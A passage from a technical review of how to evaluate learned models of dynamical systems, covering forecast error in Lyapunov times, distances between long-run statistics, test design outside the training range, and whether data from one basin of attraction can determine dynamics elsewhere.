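Reducing either the initial error or the model's one-step errors tenfold extends the useful forecast by only ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times. In the example with L = 1.05, a Lyapunov time is 1/ln 1.05, or 20.5 steps, so the 47 steps gained by cutting the one-step error to a tenth were 2.3 Lyapunov times.

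The error stops growing exponentially once it is about as large as the attractor. From then on, every model that stays on the right attractor has a normalised error of around 1.41, whether it tracked the true state for two Lyapunov times or ten. This is why Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe MSE as meaningless after some finite time. They ran the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, three times from the same initial condition. With 1% noise, the runs soon separated, and with 10% noise, prediction beyond one Lyapunov time became hopeless. They advise great care with any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system for longer than that.

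Without noise, longer comparisons are possible. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) reports relative error at one and five Lyapunov times on several three-variable chaotic systems. An error growing at the average rate increases 55-fold between the two, so a 2% error at one Lyapunov time would exceed 100% at five.

*Two-shot learning of multiple strange attractors* (2026) measures forecast horizons in Lyapunov times so that systems that run at different speeds can be compared. The score still depends on the error tolerance, which *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems* (2026) sets at 1. Raising the tolerance in Fumagalli and colleagues' formula from 0.4 to 1 would add about half a Lyapunov time to every model's score, or somewhat more if the error is already levelling off.

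Valid prediction time has two other weaknesses. It varies with the starting state, because errors grow faster in some parts of an attractor than in others. It also ignores everything after the error first crosses the threshold, so a rollout that stays realistic can get the same score as one that diverges a step later.

### Distances between long-run statistics

Once the predicted and true trajectories have separated, testers can still check whether the model matches the real system's average behavior. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025) scores short forecasts of seismic waves by RMSE and long ones by their power spectrum, because sensitivity to initial conditions makes it unreasonable to expect a long forecast to match moment by moment.

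A model can be accurate at each step and still get long-run averages wrong. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (Liu, Zanna and Bruna, 2026) distinguishes a model's one-step error from the gap between its long-run distribution and the real one. Suppose a system switches between two regimes and leaves either with probability 0.001 per step, so it spends half its time in each. If a model leaves the first regime with probability 0.002 but is correct about the second, its switching probability is never off by more than 0.001, yet it will spend only a third of its time in the first regime.

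The Wasserstein distance is a common way to compare distributions. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) describes it as the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other by moving its mass. For two equally long lists of numbers, it can be calculated by sorting both lists, pairing them off in order and averaging the absolute differences. If the true system visits 1, 2 and 3 and the model visits 7, 2 and 3, the sorted pairs are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), and the distance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.

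With several variables, there is no single way to sort the states. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the states onto a line in a random direction, does the one-dimensional calculation, and averages the results over many directions. Averaging can dilute an error that affects only one variable. If a model's whole attractor is shifted by one unit along one axis, the sliced distance is 0.5 with three variables but only 0.08 with 100. *Optimizing Reservoir Computing for Reconstructing Ergodic Properties* (2026) also uses the maximum sliced distance, which takes the direction with the largest distance and would be close to 1 in both cases.

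Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p · ln(p/q)

where p and q are the shares of time that the real system and the model spend in each small box of the state space. The number of boxes multiplies with every added variable. Liu and colleagues found this divergence too expensive to estimate for simulated fluids and compared energy spectra instead. They call the choice of a measure for long simulations an open problem.

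None of these distances depends on the order in which a system visits its states. A power spectrum adds some information about timing, because it shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. A common way to compare two spectra F and G, each smoothed and scaled to add up to 1, is the Hellinger distance:

√(1 − Σ √(F·G))

The distance between the two spectra runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no frequency in common. It would detect the error in the pendulum model that swings through the right range of angles too quickly. However, it ignores phase, so a model with the right frequencies can score well even if it is at the wrong point in every cycle.

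Comparing a model's largest Lyapunov exponent with that of the true system shows whether the model amplifies errors at the right rate. To compute the exponent, researchers multiply the Jacobians along a long rollout, take the logarithm of the product's largest stretching factor and divide by the elapsed time. A large gap between the two exponents is strong evidence against the model, but very different systems can share one exponent, so agreement is only weak evidence in its favour.

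Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, found that a model's predictive score can improve while its long-run statistics get worse. They took 12 networks trained on the Lorenz system and tuned them further to assign a higher probability to short windows of data. The networks' scores on held-out windows rose, but their distribution of states fitted the real one less well. Their largest Lyapunov exponent went from nearly correct to far too low, which means the tuned models had become too stable.

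### What do long-run statistics miss?

A model can reproduce a system's statistics without predicting its trajectory. For example, a recording of the real system from another day would match its distribution, spectrum and Lyapunov exponent but be useless as a forecast. Distances between distributions don't depend on time order at all, so randomly shuffling the recording would leave them unchanged.

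The standard way to compute these statistics also removes the part of the rollout that the initial condition affects most. Durstewitz and colleagues call for rollouts of at least 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and testers discard the start unless the model begins on the attractor. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise notes that its long-run measures are meant for the period after the system has settled. Discarding the start makes sense for describing an attractor, because the states on the way there are not part of it.

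Discarding the early part of a rollout before scoring it can remove the evidence needed to test unfamiliar starting states. Suppose a pendulum with friction starts at 175°. By the time scoring begins, the real pendulum hangs still, and so does the simulated one in any model that eventually brings it to rest there. A model whose pendulum falls twice as fast as it should therefore gets a perfect score. In a multistable system, a single long rollout also reaches only one attractor, so it doesn't show whether the model sends other starting states to the right one.

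### Averaging over a region of initial conditions

Göring and colleagues address this problem by running both the model and the real system from every point on a grid of starting states. Their statistical error is the average sliced Wasserstein distance over K such starts:

statistical error = (1/K) · Σ (sliced distance between true and predicted visits from start k)

Their topological error asks instead whether the model ends up on the right kind of attractor in the right place:

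topological error = 1 − (number of starts that pass) / K

An initial condition passes only if it meets three criteria. All the Lyapunov exponents must have the correct sign, since the signs distinguish a resting state from a repeating cycle or chaos. The largest exponent must be within 25% of the true value. The predicted and true attractors must also be close in Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on either attractor to the nearest point on the other.

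Göring and colleagues applied these errors to the Duffing system, which has two variables. At their settings, it has two resting states, at positions of about −3.2 and 3.2. They used 100 starts and allowed a Hausdorff distance of up to 0.4. Suppose a model sends every start to the right-hand state. Because the system is symmetric, the model is wrong for half the starts in a region centred on zero, so the topological error is 0.5. The statistical error for long rollouts is about 2.0, because the states are 6.3 apart, which gives a sliced distance of 4.0, and only half the starts contribute this distance. Göring and colleagues prove that both errors are proportional to the volume of the missed attractor's basin.

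The topological error also discards the first 3,000 steps of each rollout. This is less of a problem in this test because the rollout is repeated from every starting point, which still shows which attractor each one reaches, though not whether it took the right path there.

In this example, MSE would reveal the missing resting state if the test included starts from its basin. It may not reveal a missing attractor that is chaotic. Late in a rollout, a model that lacks the attractor and predicts a motionless state at its centre has an MSE of σ², half that of a perfect model (about 2σ², as calculated above). The topological error counts every start from that attractor's basin as a failure, because a resting state has no positive Lyapunov exponent. The statistical error also rises, because a single point does not match a spread of visited states.

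These errors are hard to calculate because the tester needs the true outcome from every initial condition on the grid, which is rarely available outside simulations. With ten values per variable, the grid has 100 initial conditions for two variables and ten billion for ten.

### How large a distance is too large?

A distance between distributions has no natural pass mark. Two finite recordings of the same chaotic system will differ, so even a perfect model scores above zero. Fumagalli and colleagues set a threshold by measuring how much runs of the true system vary. They simulated the Lorenz system 50,000 times, recorded 5,000 states in each run, and compared each run with a much larger reference set. They used four measures, three of which divide the state space into small boxes, and set the threshold for each at the value that 95% of the runs stayed within.

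| Measure | What it calculates | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized correlation integral | How often points of the two series lie within each of ten distances of each other, compared with the frequencies expected for the real system | 18.3 |
| Total variation | Half the summed difference between the shares of time spent in each box | 0.848 |
| Attractor exclusion | Share of the model's states in boxes that the reference never visited | 0 |
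| Attractor deviation | Half the number of boxes that only one of the two visited | 86,465 |

The first threshold comes from a known statistical distribution and the others from the simulated runs. Genuine Lorenz runs often have a total variation close to 0.8, which could be mistaken for a complete mismatch because the maximum is 1. They score this high because 5,000 states are too few to fill the boxes, so the thresholds apply only to this system, these boxes and this length of recording.

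Fumagalli and colleagues then tested reservoir computers, which pass the data through a fixed network and train only the output layer. They examined only runs that had neither diverged nor settled to a constant. For one setting of a 20-node network, attractor exclusion rejected almost every run, which made it too strict to be useful. Each of the other three measures rejected at least 26% of runs, and all four rejected the same 15%. With a deliberately poor 10-node network, only 9 of 50,000 runs passed all three of the more lenient measures.

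Passing means only that these four measures showed no significant difference, so the model could still be wrong. Also, none of the four depends on the order of the states. Fumagalli and colleagues suggest adding a similar test based on spectra.

### Summarising many rollouts

A few failed rollouts can determine the mean error. If 95 rollouts have an error of 0.1 and five have an error of a million, the mean is about 50,000 and the median is 0.1. Readers can't tell from the mean how accurate the other 95 were, or from the median how many diverged, since it would still be 0.1 if 49 of the 100 had. Testers therefore need to report the median, a measure of spread and the share of rollouts that diverged. Zhou and colleagues plot the median error with percentile bands. Singh marks diverged results in the tables and treats the size of their errors as meaningless.

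A rollout can diverge so far that its error can't be calculated. One of Liu and colleagues' models closely followed the changes in a simulated flow over the first 250 steps, but by step 30,000 its values had grown so large that the program returned "not a number". If software skips such entries when averaging, a model can look better after its worst rollouts have diverged. Leaving diverged runs out of a long-run statistic has the same effect unless the number of excluded runs is also reported.

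Any useful model should beat simple forecasts. Singh used three: always predicting the training mean, holding the last observed state, and repeating a regular pattern. At 368 steps, their normalised RMSEs were 0.94, 1.1 and 1.1. One version of the robot model scored 0.54, but another scored 3.8, which is worse than all three. As the 0.94 shows, testers should calculate the mean forecast's error instead of assuming that it is 1, because Singh's measure combines many variables and the held-out data may vary less than the training data.

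A curve of error against horizon is more informative than one number. Singh reports errors at 1, 8, 32, 100, 128 and 368 steps. Of the two versions of the model, the one with the larger error at 368 steps had the smaller error at one step on short test windows. Each point on these curves is an average over all the steps up to that horizon, so a sudden failure appears as a gradual rise.

Counting overlapping windows from a long recording can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Singh's data consist of ten episodes of about 1,000 time steps each. An episode of that length contains 601 different windows of 400 steps, but at most two that do not overlap. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so Singh counts only non-overlapping ones, which gives 20 in the whole dataset and four in the two episodes held out for testing. Even if one model does better on all four test windows,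 the exact test that Singh uses cannot give a p-value below 1/8, which is too high to establish a difference.

### Choosing a measure for the task

| Use of the model | Main measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a robot's next moves | Error at the planning horizon, from many starts | Share of rollouts that reach impossible or irrecoverable states |
| Forecasting a chaotic system | Valid prediction time in Lyapunov times | The tolerance, and the spread across starting states |
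| Simulating long-run behaviour | Distances between distributions and between spectra | The real system's score against itself, and the share of runs that diverge |
| Predicting where a system will settle | Topological error over a grid of starts | Error along the path before it settles |
| Simulating a system that conserves energy | Energy error | Timing error |

Some researchers combine several measures into one score. For example, *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* uses a weighted sum of a distribution distance, a spectral distance and the error at 20 steps. A single score is convenient for choosing a model's settings, but a model with the wrong attractor can still score well if its short forecasts are good, and the ranking of models can depend on the weights. Readers need the separate scores to tell whether the top-ranked model suits their purpose.

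## How should a test outside the training range be designed?

A good error measure does not help if the test starts from the wrong states. The starting states should differ enough from the training data that a model that has only memorised its recordings will fail, but they should not be so hard for any model to predict that a good one also appears to fail.

### An early benchmark

The benchmark that Otness and colleagues published in 2021 has separate test sets for initial conditions inside and outside the training range. It covers four simulated systems: a mass on a spring, a wave on a line, a mesh of particles joined by springs, and a fluid flowing past round obstacles.

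| System | What varies | Training range | Outside range | Training trajectories | Test trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Radius √(q² + p²) of the starting state, from position q and momentum p | 0.2–1 | 1–1.2 | 10, 500 or 1,000 | 30 |
| Wave | Width and height of the starting pulse | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 and 1.25–1.5 | 10, 25 or 50 | 6 |
| Spring mesh | Starting displacement of each of 90 movable particles | Up to 0.35 | 0.35–0.45 | 25, 50 or 100 | 15 |
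| Fluid | Radius of one or four obstacles | 0.05–0.1 | 0.025–0.05 | 25, 50 or 100 | 5 |

The simplest model was a nearest-neighbour predictor, which copies the behaviour of the closest training state. The others were a kernel method (a layer of 32,768 fixed random features with trained output weights), multilayer perceptrons of several sizes and, for the mesh and the fluid, convolutional networks. The researchers built two versions of each model, one predicting the next state and the other the rate of change, and trained three copies of every network. They calculated the mean squared error at each step, averaged it over the trajectory and compared the medians. For the test outside the training range, they used only models trained on the largest training set.

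On the spring, the nearest-neighbour error rose sharply outside the range, while the kernel method and the small rate-of-change perceptrons lost only a little accuracy. On the wave, the networks' errors rose too, but in the rate-of-change version the kernel method and a small perceptron still beat the nearest-neighbour model. On the fluid, no method did measurably worse outside the range, but with only five test trajectories, a modest increase in error could easily have gone unnoticed. On the mesh, a few models had errors of around 10 trillion both inside and outside the range, so unfamiliar initial conditions did not cause their failure.

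The kernel method had an advantage on the spring because, as Otness and colleagues define it, doubling the input doubles the output, and the spring's true rule has the same property. A kernel model therefore has the same relative error at radius 1.2 as at radius 1. That success may not carry over to a pendulum, because doubling its angle does not double the force pulling it back.

### What the nearest-neighbour baseline reveals

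The spring shows why copying fails outside the training range. Suppose the recordings extend only to radius 1 and a test starts at radius 1.2. The rate-of-change version copies a speed of 1 where the true speed is 1.2, so when the real spring has completed a cycle, the predicted one has covered only 300° and the two states are 1.2 apart. The next-state version jumps to the outermost recorded cycle at its first step and then follows it at the correct rate, so its error stays near 0.2. Inside the range, with 1,000 recorded cycles, one usually lies within about 0.001 of the test state.

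The baseline can only copy, so its error inside the training range measures how accurate memorisation alone can be. In the fluid test with one obstacle, a new obstacle was usually close to one of the 100 in the training set, so the baseline made good predictions even for flows it had never seen. Otness and colleagues found that it beat most of the neural networks when the initial conditions varied in only a few ways. With four obstacles, the baseline and the perceptrons did worse, and only larger networks such as the u-net, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions, stayed about as accurate.

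The number of variables in the state is a poor guide to difficulty. The wave is described at 125 points, but two numbers, the width and height of the starting pulse, determine everything that follows. For this reason, Otness and colleagues recommend including the baseline in every evaluation.

In a test outside the training range, the change in the baseline's error from inside the range is as informative as the size of the error. If the baseline's error rises sharply and a network's does not, the network has learned something that copying cannot provide. If the baseline does no worse outside the range, as with the fluid, a network that also does no worse has not shown that it can extrapolate. This comparison depends on how the tester scales the variables.

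### Labels that mislead

A test's name may not match its design. Ross and Heinonen (2023), in *Learning Energy Conserving Dynamics Efficiently with Hamiltonian Gaussian Processes*, call one of their tasks "initial condition extrapolation". They trained models on eight noisy trajectories from a pendulum or one of two four-variable systems, then tested them on 25 new trajectories. The starting states in both sets came from the same random procedure. The horizon did go beyond the training data, since the test trajectories were three times as long (12 seconds instead of 4 for the pendulum).

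The word "extrapolation" is partly justified here, because eight trajectories cover little of a four-variable state space. Some test starts were probably far from all the recordings, even though they came from the same distribution. Ross and Heinonen attribute their model's weak results partly to poor generalisation at new points, where its predictions revert towards zero. Measuring the distance from each test start to the training data would have shown how many starts were outside the training range.

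*JEPA-Anything* counts unseen initial conditions as out-of-distribution, which raises the same problem because an unseen start can lie in the middle of the training range. *Back to the Future* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two similar labels for different things. In its tests of predicted images, "out-of-domain" means time steps later than those in training. In its tests of falling and colliding objects, "out-of-distribution" means either new combinations of objects or trajectories stretched by interpolation to about twice as many frames. Stretching raised the mean squared error from 0.0035 to 0.0055, but this result concerns time resolution, because the interpolated frames lie between recorded ones.

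### Missing data or harder dynamics?

Even when the test states are outside the training range, a higher error there may arise because the model lacks data or because those states are harder for any model to predict. As an example of the second cause, suppose a model has learned a pendulum's dynamics exactly but is given a release angle that is wrong by 1°. This changes the predicted period by 0.4% at a release angle of 90° and by 4.9% at 175°, so the prediction goes wrong about twelve times as fast at the larger angle.

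States outside the training range can also be easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues' predicted images of falling blocks were more accurate after the time steps covered by training than during them (a signal-to-noise ratio of 38.5 against 33.4 decibels), probably because the blocks had come to rest by then. *JEPA-Anything* tests two models on Burgers' equation, a simplified description of fluid motion, with waves of higher frequency than in training. Both models' errors on these waves were about 4–5% lower at 20 steps but 3–4% higher at 50 steps.

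To separate the two causes, a tester can train a second model of the same kind on a wider range that includes the outside region, then test both models on the same states. Two ratios then describe the result:

cost of missing data = narrow model's error outside / wide model's error outside

extra difficulty = wide model's error outside / wide model's error inside

If the wide model does well on the outside states, the narrow model failed for lack of data. If both do badly, the states are hard for this kind of model, and the test shows little about extrapolation. The difficulty ratio depends on the architecture and the amount of training data, since a better model might predict the same states accurately.

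The fluid benchmark needs this control because smaller obstacles probably disturb the flow less. That would make the flow easier to predict and could have hidden a real penalty for missing data. Otness and colleagues instead attribute the absence of a penalty to the small number of quantities that varied in the starting conditions. Training a network on obstacles of both sizes would help to decide between these explanations. Unlike the other tests, the fluid test always starts the flow from rest and varies the obstacles. This changes the system itself, so the test does not isolate the effect of a new initial condition.

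The control works only if both models are tested on the same cases. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) compares 14 networks, trained on narrower or broader domains, by how many steps a simulation survived with the network running inside it. On a common test set that none of the networks had trained on, simulations tended to survive longer with networks that had larger one-step errors (a rank correlation of 0.73). One-step error had appeared to be a good guide to survival when each network had its own test set, but only because the narrow-domain model's test set contained just the two easy cases it had trained on. The control should therefore compare rollouts as well as single steps.

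The two models also need comparable amounts of data. Matching the number of trajectories leaves the wide model with fewer in each region, while matching their density gives it more in total. Running the test both ways shows whether the choice affects the result.

A control needs data from outside the training range, so the usual approach is to withhold some existing data from the model being tested. For example, with recordings of a pendulum released from angles up to 170°, the narrow model can train on releases up to 90°, and the wide model, which serves as the control, can train on all of them except the trajectories held back for testing.

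Even with a control, it may be unclear what the narrow model got wrong. In *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024) distinguish between having too few data to cover all combinations of variables and having misleading correlations in the data. They put such correlations into two simulated environments, then changed the distribution of starting states so that the test contained samples unlikely to appear in training. They scored one-step predictions by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true outcome, so higher is better. In an environment with ten interacting blocks, two models scored almost the same on familiar starts but very differently on unfamiliar ones. The model that had learned which variables affect which fell from 21.1 to 15.6, while a version that used every variable fell from 20.2 to about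 −5,400.

Log-likelihood has no lower limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. In the other environment, a grid world where a mouse looks for food and avoids monsters, the version that used every variable scored about −1.5 billion on unfamiliar starts. Yet when Yu and colleagues used it to plan the mouse's moves from such starts, the average reward fell only from 78 to 62.

### Recent benchmarks

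In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated environments, each with a test set outside the training range. Their model, a video generator with about 200 million parameters, receives one image and a sequence of actions and predicts all the following frames at once. Although this is not a rollout, the design of the outside test sets raises the same questions. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths, over the pixels that change during the video.

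| Environment | What changes in the outside set | Error inside | Error outside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | Number or position of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Stack Cube | Where the cube must go | 10.9 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Push Rope | Rope length, from 2.0–2.8 m to 3.1 m | 2.6 | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Cloth Move | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 | 1.5 |
| Push Sand | Amount or layout of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
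| Pour Water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Robot Arm | Targets in a larger workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
| Reacher | Targets in corners left out of training | 5.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the model predicts simple geometric motion well but does worse with complex joints, deformable objects and particles. The table only partly supports this. The researchers describe the two-jointed Reacher arm as nearly unaffected because a similarity score for the whole image did not change, but the error in the moving pixels rose by 58%. Push Rope has the largest relative increase in error, although the pusher has only two controls.

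The sizes of the shifts are not comparable either. The outside rope is 11% longer than the longest training rope, and no common scale relates that to a larger workspace or a different amount of water. A large ratio may therefore reflect a large shift instead of difficult physics. Without wider-range controls, it is also unclear whether Push Cube's error is lower outside because its outside videos are easier. In a variant of Cloth Move with two independently controlled arms, the error over all pixels was also lower outside (5.5) than inside (9.4).

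Even the description of the shift can be unclear. For Push Sand, the main text describes a larger number of particles, while the appendix describes new random seeds that produce unseen layouts. A new seed alone would normally give a new sample from the training distribution. For Push Cube, the main text mentions unseen numbers of cubes, and the appendix also describes cubes near the edges of the table.

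*ATLAS* (2026), which tests planning with learned models, labels its test episodes by their distance from the training data. It takes 50,000 training states, puts every variable on a common scale and measures how far each state on an expert's path lies from its 50 nearest training states. It averages these distances over the path and labels the farther half of the 200 test episodes out-of-distribution. This rule covers the whole path as well as the start, and because it does not use the tested models, it cannot favour one of them. But splitting at the median always labels 100 episodes out-of-distribution, even if the training data cover them all.

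In a task with two rooms, the success rate of the ATLAS method fell from 87% on the nearer half to 61% on the farther half, while that of the competing method LeWM fell from 75% to 41%. In the other two tasks, ATLAS had the higher success rate on both halves, but the two methods' rates fell by almost the same amount with distance, about 6 percentage points when pushing a T-shaped block and 15 when moving a cube. A higher score on the outside set therefore need not mean a smaller drop in success rate on leaving familiar states. Some of the drop may also come from harder tasks, since both methods did worse together.

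### A protocol

A test report should begin by stating the training range, the test range and any other differences between training and testing. Physical parameters, time step and horizon should stay the same unless they are what is being tested. Robot tests need particular care, because changing the controller changes both the actions and the states the robot reaches.

The next step is to check which test states are outside the training range. Otness and colleagues' out-of-range spring starts are outside by construction, because the radius sets the energy and each start has more energy than any in training. Checking position and momentum separately would miss about half of them. In one test of energy-conserving models, only 9 of 30 states meant to be outside the training range actually were. The check should cover the whole true trajectory. A frictionless spring that starts outside stays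 outside, but friction can bring the mesh back to states like those in training, and an average over the whole run then understates the difficulty of the start.

Distance from the training range should then increase in steps. A single outside set cannot show whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at some point, and it may be farther from the training range than it looks. The mesh's outside range begins where its training range ends, but the test moves all 90 particles into the outer ring at once. If the displacements are spread evenly over each area, their root mean square is 63% larger than in training. A smaller step could move only some of the particles beyond the training limit.

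Testers should plot error against distance from the training range and prediction horizon together. Faults that build up slowly may not appear over a short horizon, and over a long one all the models' predictions may have become useless, making the models hard to tell apart.

In a multistable system, the test should include initial conditions from every basin of attraction, with some close to each boundary, and each basin should have its own score. If one basin contains 5% of the initial conditions, a model that gets all of them wrong can still have an overall accuracy of 95%.

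Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because copies that agree inside the range may disagree widely outside it. Yu and colleagues trained five copies of a graph network on an environment with two blocks. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.7 on familiar starts and 23.4 on unfamiliar ones. A test should report the spread between copies separately from the spread between starting states. Otness and colleagues combined the two in their plots, so a reader cannot tell whether a wide range of errors comes from a few difficult starts or one bad copy.

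Finally, developers should not use the outside set to choose the architecture, the settings or when to stop training. If 20 equally good models have outside scores that differ only by chance, the one with the best score will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is, on average, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A developer who wants to select models by their accuracy outside the range needs a second outside set for the final test, preferably from a different region.

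The table uses hypothetical numbers to show what a result might look like. The narrow model was trained on pendulum releases up to 90° and the wide model on releases up to 170°. Each entry is the median angle error in radians over many starts and ten training seeds.

| Release angle | Narrow model, after 1 s | Narrow model, after 10 s | Wide model, after 1 s | Wide model, after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
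| 70–90° (inside) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 90–110° | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 110–130° | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 130–150° | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 150–170° | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

A one-second test would show no problem just outside the training range, where the ten-second error has already more than doubled. In the last row, the narrow model's ten-second error is 38 times its error inside the range. Missing data explain only part of this increase, since the wide model's error also rises, by a factor of 7.5, because releases near the top are harder to predict. The ratio of the narrow model's error to the wide model's on the same starts measures the effect of missing data. That ratio is about 4 in the last row and nearly 11 at 130–150°. It is lower near the top because the narrow model's predictions there are already so poor that its error has little room to grow,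 not because missing data matter less.

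## Can data from one region determine the dynamics elsewhere?

Testers can train a control model on a wider range only if they have data from that range, and often they don't. For example, a neuroscientist may have recordings of a neuron at rest but none of the steady firing it could also settle into. Whether a model can learn the firing behaviour from the resting recordings depends more on the assumptions built into the model about the form of the neuron's dynamics than on the number of recordings.

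### Many rules fit one basin

In a multistable system, a trajectory never leaves its basin of attraction, so even an infinitely long recording from one basin contains no state from another. Göring and colleagues ask whether a model that is perfect in one basin must also be correct in the others.

A system with one variable shows why it need not be. Suppose the true rule is

dx/dt = x − x³

This system has resting states at −1 and 1, and zero divides their basins. If every recording starts to the left of zero, the recordings fit the true rule perfectly. They fit equally well any rule that keeps x − x³ on the left and uses

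dx/dt = x − x³/r² for x > 0

The two halves join smoothly at zero, but the right-hand resting state is at r instead of 1. Since r can be any positive number, infinitely many rules fit the data but give different dynamics on the unrecorded side.

The general proof by Göring and colleagues uses the same idea. They start with the true rule and choose a small patch of the unseen basin, away from that basin's attractor. Inside the patch, they replace the true rule with one that has an attracting resting state, and they blend the two smoothly at the edges. The altered rule is identical to the true one throughout the recorded basin, so its error there is zero. In the other basin, some trajectories now settle at a resting state that the true system does not have. This false state could sit anywhere in the patch, so there are infinitely many wrong models.

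The theorem assumes that the system is multistable, that the model class contains every rule with a continuous first derivative, and that the unseen region is not topologically transitive. The third condition means that trajectories starting in some parts of the region never reach certain other parts, as in a basin whose trajectories settle into a resting state. The training loss does not matter, and neither does the amount of data, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the recorded basin perfectly.

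### A known list of terms can settle the question

The ambiguity disappears if the form of the rule is known. In the one-variable example, suppose the rule must be ax + bx² + cx³. Exact rates at three different points on the left then give a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1. The resulting rule, x − x³, has a resting state at x = 1, where there are no data.

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) applies this idea to recorded data. The user writes a library of candidate terms, such as all products of the variables up to third order. The program estimates the rates of change from successive recorded states, evaluates every candidate term at those states and uses regression to find the coefficients that best reproduce the rates. It keeps only a few terms, for example by dropping those with small coefficients and fitting the rest again.

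Göring and colleagues tested SINDy on the Duffing oscillator, the system with two resting states that they also used to demonstrate their error measures:

dx/dt = y
dy/dt = x − 0.1x³ − 0.5y

Given data from one basin of the Duffing oscillator and a library that included the cubic term, SINDy recovered the dynamics of both basins. It did the same for a three-variable system with two chaotic attractors. Without the cubic term, it failed on the Duffing oscillator. A short calculation shows what can go wrong. Near the left-hand resting state at −3.16, the best second-order approximation to x − 0.1x³ is zero only at −3.16 and −1.05. A model built on it puts the dividing point between the basins at −1.05 instead of 0 and has no resting state on the right.

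The theorem for this case assumes that the true rule is a weighted sum of library terms and that the data include at least one noise-free trajectory that satisfies no algebraic equation in those terms. Under these assumptions, every model with zero error in the training basin is the true rule, so it is correct everywhere.

Nobody knows the correct library of terms for a brain or a climate, and Göring and colleagues note that SINDy fails on many measured datasets from complex systems. A poor fit inside the training range is a useful sign that terms are missing. Adding every conceivable term does not solve the problem, because the data may then not determine all the coefficients.

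### Trajectories that leave the equations open

The condition about algebraic equations excludes some very ordinary recordings. A frictionless oscillator with dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, started at x = 1 and y = 0, moves round the circle x² + y² = 1 for ever. The expression 1 − x² − y² is therefore zero at every recorded state, and adding multiples of it changes nothing in the fit:

dx/dt = y + kx(1 − x² − y²)
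dy/dt = −x + ky(1 − x² − y²)

These equations match the recording for any k. If the real oscillator starts 0.5 from the centre, it stays at that distance. From the same start, the model spirals out to the circle within one turn when k = 1 and spirals in to the centre when k = −1.

Göring and colleagues' quick check for this problem is to calculate whether any combination of library terms is zero at every recorded state. For the circle and a library up to third order, they find three independent combinations, namely the expression above and its products with x and y. If no such combination exists and the library is correct, SINDy will generalise. If one does exist, the user needs a different trajectory or a shorter library.

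Deleting terms from the library can make the answer unique but wrong. On the unit circle, x equals x³ + xy², so a library that kept the cubic terms and dropped x would lead to a single wrong rule. SINDy reduces this risk by searching for rules with few terms, since x is one term and x³ + xy² is two.

Göring and colleagues tested SINDy on a system with two cycles, one inside the other. SINDy found the right rule from a trajectory that contained the inner cycle, which satisfies no algebraic equation, but a wrong one from the outer cycle, which is a circle. It had the correct library in both cases.

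If a system conserves energy or a similar quantity, choosing another trajectory may not help, because that quantity stays constant along every trajectory. In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) work out when a single noise-free trajectory is compatible with only one rule. The answer depends on which rules are allowed. Besides continuous rules, they consider analytic ones, which equal a power series near every point, so their values on any small patch determine them everywhere. Polynomials, sines and networks built from the tanh function are all analytic.

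| Rules allowed | When one exact trajectory fixes the rule | Frictionless oscillator | Oscillator with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any continuous rule | Only if it comes arbitrarily close to every state | No | No |
| Analytic rules | Never if the system conserves an analytic quantity | No | Yes |
| Sums of library polynomials | If it satisfies no algebraic equation in the terms | Only with a short enough library | Yes |

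If the rule is assumed to be analytic, a single trajectory of the oscillator with friction determines it everywhere, because the trajectory is a spiral. If two analytic rules agree along the spiral, their difference is zero wherever the spiral crosses a straight line through the centre. The spiral crosses each such line infinitely often, ever closer to the centre, and an analytic function whose zeros accumulate at the centre is zero along the whole line. Since this holds for every line through the centre, the two rules are the same.

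Duffing trajectories also spiral into their resting states, so the same argument applies to them. In principle, if the rule is analytic, one perfect recording from the left-hand basin determines the dynamics in the right-hand basin. This does not help much in practice, because analytic functions can approximate the patched rules described earlier as closely as anyone likes. With any measurement error, however small, more than one analytic rule fits the recording.

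Shumaylov and colleagues argue that chaos makes a system easier to identify, since a chaotic trajectory covers more of the state space. They prove that one trajectory of the Lorenz system is enough to distinguish it from all other systems with analytic rules. In their simulations of Lorenz-96, a larger model of the atmosphere, prediction outside the training distribution began to work as the system became chaotic. However, a multistable system has several attractors, and a chaotic trajectory covers only one of them.

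### What trained networks did with one basin

Before Göring and colleagues, few researchers had tested whether data from one region can determine the dynamics elsewhere. In their survey of 59 papers, 29 benchmarks were three-variable chaotic systems and three were multistable systems. For their main test, they trained models on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing oscillator and scored each model over both basins. They trained three types of model 50 times each: a neural ODE (a network that learns the rate of change), a piecewise-linear recurrent network and a reservoir computer (explained in the next part).

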